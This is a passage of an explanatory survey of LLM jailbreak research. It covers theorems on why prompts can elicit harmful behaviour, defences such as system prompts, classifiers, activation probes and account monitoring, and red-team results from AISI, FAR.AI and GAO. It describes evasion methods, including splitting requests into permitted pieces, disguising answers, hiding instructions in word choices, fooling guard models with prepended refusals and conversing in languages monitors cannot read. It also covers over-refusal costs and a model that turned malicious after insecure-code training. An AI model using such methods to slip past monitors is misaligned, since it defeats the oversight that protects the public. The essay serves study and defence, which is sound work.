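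Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested a similar idea by giving models long runs of examples. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that chat training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back. Formulas with no basis in Bayes' rule fitted the data about as well, so the researchers don't claim to have shown that language models follow the rule.

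Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave the same chat model up to 128 examples of how a narcissist, say, might answer yes-or-no questions. A formula based on Bayes' rule predicted the model's later answers with a correlation of 0.98 on data the researchers had not used to fit it. But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. If the logarithm of the odds grew with the square root of the number of sentences, for instance, even odds would take 191 sentences for the one-in-a-million model and 764 for the one-in-a-trillion model. The attacker would then need four times as many sentences, which is better for the defender than if the evidence grew in proportion to their number, but still a small gain from a millionfold improvement.

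In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a broader argument that models contain something like these components. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Their evidence includes a model that began to express a wish to harm people after researchers trained it to write insecure code. This would make sense if the training favoured a malicious character over a helpful one. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this account explains. It may explain less as developers do more reinforcement learning, a question that a LessWrong commenter on the paper considers especially important.

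Even if a model contains a harmful component, hostile text does not necessarily strengthen it. If the well-behaved component covers plenty of conversations in which a user is hostile and the assistant declines, then a hostile message is evidence about the user and hardly changes the odds between the two components. Adversarial training supplies such conversations, so it may lower β as well as *a*. This defence evidently failed for Llama 2, which changed its behaviour even though Wolf and colleagues ended each hostile sentence with the marker that closes a user's turn. But that result is weak evidence about a model with as much training against attackers as GPT-6 Astra.

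### Whether an attacker can find the prompt

An attacker still has to find the prompt that the proof shows to exist. Wolf and colleagues' method is to use text from the harmful component, and they proved that, under one further condition, most such prompts work if they are long enough. An attacker can't extract that text from the model directly but can fine-tune a copy to produce something similar, as Wolf and colleagues did. Fine-tuning a copy requires the model's weights, which are public for Llama 2 but not for the models behind ChatGPT.

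The recipe is also partly circular, because an attacker whose substitute can already write the harmful material doesn't need to get it from another chatbot. The method becomes dangerous if a less knowledgeable substitute can set the tone and the target then supplies the knowledge, but experiments on disagreeableness don't test whether this happens.

Newer theorems also prove that inputs producing a given output exist, without showing how to find them. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They proved that for almost every setting of a transformer's weights, every possible output has some input that produces it. A model with randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being an exception, so training is very unlikely to produce one.

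However, their proof assumes that the attacker can directly set the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts words. These values may not match any word, so the proof doesn't cover typed prompts. In a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab got GPT-2 to output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after its training. They had to know the sentence in advance, so the method can't extract a secret the attacker doesn't already have. They reply that an attacker may only need to force a harmless opening, after which the model is more likely to supply the harmful part itself. This is how the competing-objectives attacks work. They add that attackers need to succeed only some of the time, so models could still be at risk even though the hardest searches may be intractable.

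*Mission Impossible* (2024) also proves that jailbreaks exist, on the assumption that a model can still explain harmful concepts meaningfully after safety training. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends the theorem to argue that no set of guardrails can be complete. Guardrails would be incomplete even if they let through only one harmful prompt in a century, so only measurement can show how much work real attackers need to do.

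### Short conversations and missing components

Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length could, in theory, protect a well-trained model. With β at 1 and a limit of 20 sentences, a starting weight of one in 50 billion would keep the harmful component's share below 1%. With β at 5, the lowest of their estimates, the weight would have to be less than one in 10^45. A model would be easier to protect with a limit of two or three sentences, but nobody could then use it to check a contract. Even a limit that short wouldn't guarantee safety, because β is an average and a few sentences with an unusually strong effect might be enough to bring out the harmful behavior.

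In a conversation, the model's replies also count as evidence. A safe reply favours the well-behaved component, so the attacker must write more for the theorem's guarantee to hold, roughly in proportion to how much the model has written. A reply that concedes something to the attacker favours the harmful component, which may partly explain why gradual attacks work.

Wolf and colleagues recommend controlling a model while it runs, for example by steering, which adjusts its internal activity. But Bigelow and colleagues found that steering adds a roughly fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. If that also holds for safety, steering a model away from harm by a constant amount has the same effect as reducing *a*, and a longer prompt can overcome it.

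The theorem would not apply if training removed the harmful component entirely, because if *a* is exactly zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the prompt. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that common training methods can't do this because they only shift probabilities, so any output that was possible before remains possible. Their claim is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that the remaining risk is large. If each request had a 10^−30 chance of a harmful answer, a billion people could make a thousand requests a day for a century and almost certainly never see one, so a probability that small matters only if a prompt can raise it.

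Dutt and colleagues also tested filters of increasing strength around several models. The rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harmful output largely by keywords, which can flag harmless answers, so some of the remaining cases may be false alarms.

They suggest that reaching zero may require changing what a model can represent. A developer could try leaving harmful material out of pretraining, but much of the knowledge needed to make a poison is also ordinary chemistry. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, says the impossibility theorems suggest that developers may be unable to remove a behaviour without damaging general abilities. That goes beyond what Wolf and colleagues proved, because their theorem assumes that a harmful component remains and doesn't address how removing it would affect those abilities.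 The survey still treats it as an open question whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable.

### What the theory rules out

If the theorem's conditions hold, developers can't make a useful model safe against prompts of every length just by making its harmful behaviour rarer. That fits OpenAI's view that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any such model.

The theorems concern prompts that an attacker has chosen, so a model they apply to could still almost never fail in ordinary use. It could also take experts months to break, because none of the theorems shows that the prompt is easy to find. Some harms may be harder to elicit than others, so a chatbot that anyone can make rude might still be very hard to get weapons advice from. Proofs about a model alone also don't settle what a whole product can prevent, though *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*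 (2025) proves that prompt filters outside the model have limits of their own.

The formula also suggests that reducing β is a better target for training than making the harmful component rarer. If that component starts with a weight of one in a million, halving β lengthens the prompt needed for even odds as much as making the component a million times rarer. Training might also make β shrink as a prompt grows longer. If the decline were slow, an attacker could still succeed by writing more, because the evidence would keep adding up. But if β fell so fast that even an endless prompt supplied too little evidence to overcome the starting weight, the theorem would no longer guarantee that a successful prompt exists.

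## The case that safety must come from the whole deployed system

A thief who wants a fake password-reset email may not need a jailbreak. He can ask for a routine message from an IT department and add the link to his fake login page himself, so the malicious part never reaches the chatbot. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use cases like this to argue that whether an answer is harmful often depends on who wants it and why, which users can hide from the model. They conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

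### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks may be fixable. They worry about misuse in which the model behaves as its developer intended. A phishing email is usually an ordinary email, so a model that could never write one would have to refuse to write any email. A model that stated only truths could still summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context later. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general laboratory work, which biologists ask about every day.

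They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them. The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers block all intimate images anyway, because they lose little by doing so. The decision in these cases seems to depend on how much legitimate use a developer must give up to block the harmful kind.

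Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that developers need to choose case by case. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since the original essay allows exceptions. The emphasis on context is familiar in older fields of safety engineering. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits, whereas work on the most advanced AI models is typically not tied to a specific use.

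Parts of the 2024 essay are out of date. It treats refusal as all or nothing, but newer models can give partial help. It also says that the information a bioterrorist needs is readily available online. Anthropic now judges that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so a refusal may withhold more than a web search would supply. The essay's central point has held up better, since outside testers made some progress towards cyberattacks with Fable 5.1 by splitting the work into requests that Anthropic's rules allowed.

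### Training as one layer

Developers defend a milder version of the argument, in which training is one layer of protection among several. OpenAI calls its arrangement a "safety stack". Anthropic's researchers compare theirs to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, 1% get past both, but the second layer adds nothing if both miss the same requests.

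OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, any of which a safeguard might interrupt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate this effect in *Constitutional Classifiers*, assuming that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which understates the attacker's chances because a universal jailbreak that works on the first step will probably work on the second.

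### Instructions from the product

The system prompt is the cheapest layer to change. In Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with and without the claude.ai prompt, the improvement came from instructions alone. Here are the error rates for that model and three others, on single requests:

| Model | Harmful answers, no prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai prompt | Over-refusals, no prompt | Over-refusals, claude.ai prompt |
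|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest failure rate of the four models without a prompt and almost the lowest with one. Its failures fell by a factor of 11, while those of the other models fell by factors of between 2.5 and 7. Anyone who ranked these products by the bare models' scores would therefore have ranked them badly.

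Most of the bare model's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts and found a new paragraph instructing Fable 5.1 to explain overdose signs and dangerous drug interactions, withhold dosing protocols, and point people to harm-reduction websites. This addition probably accounts for some of the unusually large gain. Willison also found that parts of the prompt remain unpublished, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what produces the behaviour.

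The prompt prevented 4.86 harmful answers per hundred harmful requests and caused 0.34 extra refusals per hundred harmless requests on sensitive subjects. If people sent more than about 14 of those harmless requests for every harmful one, the mistaken refusals would outnumber the harmful answers prevented. The prompt may still be worth using, since a mistaken refusal usually does less damage than a harmful answer.

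People who favour training can cite this result as support, because the model evidently could already answer safely and training had taught it to follow the instructions that brought this out. But the same training produces different levels of safety in different products, since a business that builds on the bare model and writes no safety instructions gets the higher failure rate. Anthropic urges such customers to add their own.

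A developer can also train instructions into the model, as OpenAI did with its safety policy in deliberative alignment. Anthropic could presumably do the same with much of the claude.ai prompt. One reason not to is that customers have different needs. For example, a charity that works with drug users might want the advice on safer injection that claude.ai withholds.

The comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less than it may appear to. Every user gets the same basic safety instructions, which contain no information about who is asking or why, and Anthropic already considered the test requests harmful. A system prompt is also a poor backup safeguard because it works only while the model follows it, and in Wolf and colleagues' experiment Llama 2 soon stopped doing so.

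### Separate classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's 2025 system, uses two extra models to guard the chatbot. As in Constitutional AI, the training starts from written rules, in this case lists of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues used these lists to produce training examples for the two models. The list for chemical weapons, for example, permitted explanations of household chemicals and forbade help with purifying restricted ones.

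A model without safety training wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating and rewording them and adding known kinds of jailbreak. They also had a model generate new attacks, and mixed in ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. They then fine-tuned one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers. To cover a new danger, a developer can revise the lists and generate new data without retraining the chatbot.

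The input classifier checks a request before the chatbot replies. As the chatbot replies, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of one) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. It stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on thousands of automated attempts to extract information about chemical weapons, disguised in ways they had left out of the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts by itself and 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations (0.38 percentage points). They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

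In the longer human test, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a successful jailbreak. None of their reports answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. The practical version had a tolerable false-alarm rate but had not faced the same human attackers.

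*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that earlier studies may have overestimated the danger of jailbreaks because they attacked models without filters. Nearly every jailbreak tested in the paper could be detected by at least one filter. But a product that ran every filter would also produce every filter's false alarms, and Xin and colleagues say the balance between catching attacks and allowing harmless requests still needs work.

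In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. One spread a harmful request across innocent-looking pieces. The other got the chatbot to disguise its answer, sometimes so that the answer made sense only alongside the request. Such disguises can make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

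The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It needed about 50% more computing than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they looked for a less compute-intensive way to decide which conversations it should check.

### Probes inside the model

As a model generates text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harm score. Because the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the score over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word does not trigger the probe.

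In the final system, tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block. It can tolerate an oversensitive probe because a false alarm at this stage leads to a second check, not a refusal.

The researchers compared four versions. They counted a serious weakness whenever an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions:

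| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

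The newer system uses about one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier does. The improvement in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. They found only one, which is encouraging but could be luck. The fall in refusals is also smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

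No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers in the bounty programme for the third system in the table had not found one either, but experts outside the programme then broke it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final system therefore shows that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, but one may still exist.

The probe also helped because it made different mistakes from a separate classifier. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with one classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, as the Swiss cheese comparison would predict.

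OpenAI added similar classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol. When the model's activations look suspicious, the system pauses the answer while a second model checks it. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The UK's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing.

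Developers can at least repair these layers after release. Before bringing back Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to block the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. Because this result is for a known attack, it is weak evidence of how well the system would resist a new one.

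### Accounts and vetted users

A company can also look at what an account does over time. One message supposedly from an IT department proves little, but 200 such messages to customers of the same bank are much stronger evidence of phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that investigators have an easier task than the model because they can examine hundreds of requests together and use a real attack as evidence of intent. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter misuse.

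When an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI subjects it to further automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI can then restrict the account's access, suggest that the user apply for vetting, or ban the account. If the monitor had an independent 80.6% chance of flagging each dangerous cybersecurity request, an account that made five would escape notice fewer than three times in 10,000. The chances may not be independent, however, because a disguise that gets past the monitor once may work again. Someone who needs only one answer may also get it before any review begins.

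Vetted access supplies some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say models lack. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2. OpenAI's programmes verify users' identities and give them more help with risky work, but still monitor use and forbid the most dangerous assistance.

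Verification is better at establishing who holds an account than what each request is for. An employee of a vetted laboratory could misuse their access, or someone could steal a vetted researcher's password. OpenAI requires individual members of its cybersecurity programme to turn on stronger account security, which helps protect against stolen passwords but not against misuse by the account holder.

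### Blind spots in the filters

Classifiers learn from examples, so they can pick up misleading patterns just as chatbots can. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets used to train guard models, which are classifiers for harmful text. One contained 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". A guard model trained on this data could learn that an answer is safe if it contains an apology and a refusal, even when harmful instructions follow.

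The researchers tested nine guards by adding a stock refusal to otherwise unchanged harmful answers. The worst-affected guard changed its verdict to "unharmful" for 38% of these answers in response to at least one of three refusals placed at the start. Adding unrelated sentences instead changed its verdict for less than 1%. Two guards trained on a dataset with more varied safe answers were much less vulnerable, which supports the explanation that the training data caused the problem.

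A model can give this kind of answer without being attacked. Without its system prompt, Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. A guard with the weakness Feng and colleagues describe could miss the very failures it was meant to catch. But they tested publicly released guards, not the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use in their products.

The flaw also seems largely repairable. Feng and colleagues identified small parts of seven guards associated with the mistake and suppressed those parts without retraining. The average failure rate for refusals at the start of an answer fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognised harmful text and real refusals about as well as before.

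### What a cryptographic proof says about filters

Ball and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, describe a limit on filters that better training data cannot remove. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that someone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a certain amount of computation. An attacker seals a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and uses the sealed text to determine the seemingly random word choices in an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough computing time can recover the puzzle and open it, but a much faster filter can't open it or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

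Developers want a filter to use less computation than the chatbot, so the assumption about speed is realistic. The assumption about the model is less realistic. The theorem proves that some model exists for which every such filter fails, and the researchers admit that the model they construct is contrived. This means no filtering method can work for every possible model, but it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would find and solve a puzzle hidden in someone's choice of words.

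The researchers reply that people have exploited weaknesses that seemed contrived before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by using a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical edge case. The theft is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, though it gives little idea of how likely an attack on a chatbot is.

Checking the chatbot's answer solves part of the problem. If a hidden instruction leads the chatbot to write a poison recipe in plain language, an output filter can recognise the recipe. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can fail too, even when they use more computing than the chatbot. Their proof applies when the harm is itself hard to recognise, as it might be in a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

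The theorems about prompts apply to filters that cannot inspect the model's internals. A probe uses numbers the model produces internally while working on the request, so in principle it could detect a harmful instruction after the model has solved the puzzle hiding it, although the probe's training may not have prepared it for that instruction. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't leave all the judgement to outside filters. Someone who regards training as one layer among several could accept that conclusion.

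### Missing layers and blocked users

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the original developer's system prompt, classifiers or account checks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that other defences remain. An email scanner, for example, can block a malicious link whether a person or a model wrote the message. They suggest judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of tools people already have.

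In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities. That assessment doesn't apply to today's best models. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on part of the Firefox browser, though the test setup lacked some of the browser's usual defences. An open model with that ability would give many attackers a new capability. Narayanan and Kapoor also want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, but that would do little to stop a criminal who runs one privately.

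For closed models, the main complaint comes from legitimate users. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% refusal rate applies to classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5 had wider restrictions and sent flagged requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early statement from Anthropic that more than 95% of sessions had no such switch, so just under one in 20 could still have been interrupted. The post describes the filters as apparently quite sensitive and potentially frustrating.

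*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. By contrast, the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges the inconvenience and lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

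Narrower rules can spare some of these users. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the technique is more useful to attackers. But its classifiers intervened so consistently during Anthropic's tests of cyberattack ability that the public version performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A security researcher without vetted access therefore gets little of the new model's skill at such work, even with a good reason for asking.

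## How much effort it takes to get past the safeguards

Most people in this debate accept that a determined expert can jailbreak today's chatbots, but they disagree about how much time, money and skill it takes, and how fast those requirements are rising. People who trust training expect each round of it to remove more weaknesses, so the effort required should keep rising without limit until nobody is willing to make it. People who think every useful model has some prompt that will break it also expect the effort to rise, but they expect persistent attackers to succeed eventually. People who focus on the whole deployed system expect the effort to depend mostly on the safeguards around the model, so the same model might take minutes to break in one product and weeks in another.

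A single figure can't show which of these views is right. If a jailbreak took five hours to find last year and takes fifty this year, all three camps can cite the result as support. Comparisons that change only one thing, such as the topic or the layers of safeguards, are more useful, and testers have now published a few.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and try to extract answers that a company's policy forbids. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

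AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the older system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the newer system's, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The ratio partly reflects a difference in the expert's task. On the older system, the expert only had to find and apply a public attack, while the newer one required developing a new attack. Blocking the known attack might alone account for much of the increase. AISI doesn't name the two systems, so they may also come from different companies. It also cautions that a model's compliance is an imperfect guide to danger, because the answers may be wrong or too technical for a novice.

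In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that the team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm on the same model. Biological misuse took longer because the company had put more work into defending against it.

That supports the view that effort depends on layers of safeguards, but less decisively than it seems to, because a company that singles out biology for protection may give it extra safety training as well as extra classifiers. AISI credits both for the progress in biology, along with quicker repair of reported jailbreaks, and all three may have contributed to the five hours. AISI also found that coverage was patchy even in a defended category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

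The effort needed varies almost as much between companies as between topics. Davies said it took about 30 minutes to get past the safeguards on one provider's latest model and five hours on another's. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies called hours "a pretty rough metric", and the time depends heavily on who is attacking. But all these figures come from one team, so differences in skill between testers probably explain little of the gaps.

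### Capability and resistance

More capable models were only a little more resistant to jailbreaks, on average, in a public attack competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan. Davies says some people used to think that models would become hard to jailbreak once they were clever enough to understand what a user was up to. AISI tested this by plotting each model's resistance to a selection of the competition's attacks against its score on GPQA, a difficult science test. Differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The average gain was far smaller than the 40-fold rise between AISI's two systems.

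The models in this comparison had received different amounts of safety work, which could hide a real benefit of capability. A better test would give models of different capability the same safety training. Greater capability can also make a system easier to attack. If the chatbot can converse in a language that its monitoring model can't process, a user can hold a forbidden conversation undetected.

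This evidence counts against the hope that the problem will disappear by itself as models improve. AISI attributes most of the differences in protection to how much effort and money companies put into it. That is consistent with the view of people who trust training, since they expect the improvement to come from safety training and not from intelligence.

### The newer figures

The time needed to get past the safeguards has not kept multiplying by 40 every six months, at least for cyberattacks. At that rate, seven hours would have become 280 hours after six months and 11,200 after a year. In spring 2026, according to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

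GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July. AISI found jailbreaks in each round of testing, often needing only hours to develop them. OpenAI reports that the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. But unlike a criminal, AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they could see immediately which messages the classifiers had flagged. An outsider would probably have needed longer. OpenAI worked to block the particular jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

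OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years for a single chip. It tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| Condition | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards on | 10.0% |
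| Jailbreak, with the repaired safeguards on | 0% |

The second row suggests that the jailbroken model kept almost all of its ability, and that its own training did little to prevent it from doing these tasks. Nearly all the protection seems to have come from the blocking. This is better evidence for layered systems than most, because it compares one model under one attack with the blocking on and off. However, it covers only one attack, which OpenAI had already seen when it made the repairs. The 80 years of chip time don't show how hard the system was to break, since AISI's experts found working jailbreaks in hours.

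Attackers are improving too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies had observed that the institute's attackers became more sophisticated whenever defenders made progress, and concluded that developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated opponents.

Testers of Anthropic's newest published classifiers for biology and chemistry had found no universal jailbreak after an estimated 1,736 hours. A different team did that work under different rules, so the result isn't directly comparable with AISI's series, but it suggests that the effort needed to get past safeguards has risen faster in those fields than in cybersecurity.

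### The same attacks on four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures in dollars how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI tested leading models from four companies in the summer of 2026. The team built 1,500 attacks from mostly public techniques, combining the techniques at random for 1,000 attacks and with an experienced red-teamer's guidance for the other 500. The harmful requests covered cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five areas.

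| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The hardest product to break cost more than 200 times as much to break as the easiest, though both were on sale in the same week. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, points out that an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. The extra hours of work that the best-defended company forces on attackers may therefore do little for public safety while a comparably capable model costs $58 to break.

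With expert guidance, the team found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, however, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

Even when none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work could be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways, so several hundred thousand working attacks could in principle remain. The automated graders also missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged to be real jailbreaks, and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The team did find ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be spread quite so evenly, but the biology counts are probably too low.

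More importantly, Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance, leaving out methods that adjust to the model's replies. They say such methods can be particularly effective against well-defended systems but cost much more to run. Their omission would explain how GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks in the same month that OpenAI reported AISI's successes against it. GPT-5.5 also withstood them, a few months after AISI got past its safeguards in six hours.

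### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026 investigators at GAO, the US Congress's audit office, tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They chose these four because usage statistics showed they were the most used platforms. After consulting experts, they settled on two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each.

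GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that all four produced a feasible plan, each in under 12 hours. Each time, the platforms refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these obstacles with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

The information in the plans was already public, but GAO was worried that the platforms pulled it together within hours, when the same work might otherwise take weeks or months. Organising public facts can be a real help. In an AISI study on recovering viruses in the laboratory, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure as those who had only the internet.

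GAO labelled the platforms A to D in its results, so readers can't match the results to companies or tell whether the models that did worst in FAR.AI's test also failed fastest in GAO's. GAO tested only one scenario per platform, so its results are weak evidence of how often such an attempt would succeed. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that company officials generally said they would keep improving safety, which, at least as summarized, commits them to nothing specific.

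### Outside testers against Claude Fable 5.1

Two months before GAO's result came out, outside firms hired by Anthropic to try to get past Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards had a very different result. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make the model reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The firm found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

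Of the 11 possible breaks reported, Anthropic decided that one was permitted use. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed. Six of the ten produced no working attack. The other four did, but only after a weaker model had supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable's help. If that is right, these breaks would be fairly harmless.

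Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 200 queries, half of them harmful and half dual-use. It got useful information for two, both dual-use. The true success rate for harmful queries like these could still be as high as about 3%, but no successes in 100 is a strong result against an attacker built for the purpose.

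All of this testing concerned cyber misuse with the full safeguards on, so it provides no evidence about bombs, fraud or self-harm, and little about the model without them. In Anthropic's own tests, the model without safeguards gave harmful answers to about one in 20 direct harmful requests. A buyer who read only the cyber results would be misled about how that model behaves in other areas.

### How the results fit together

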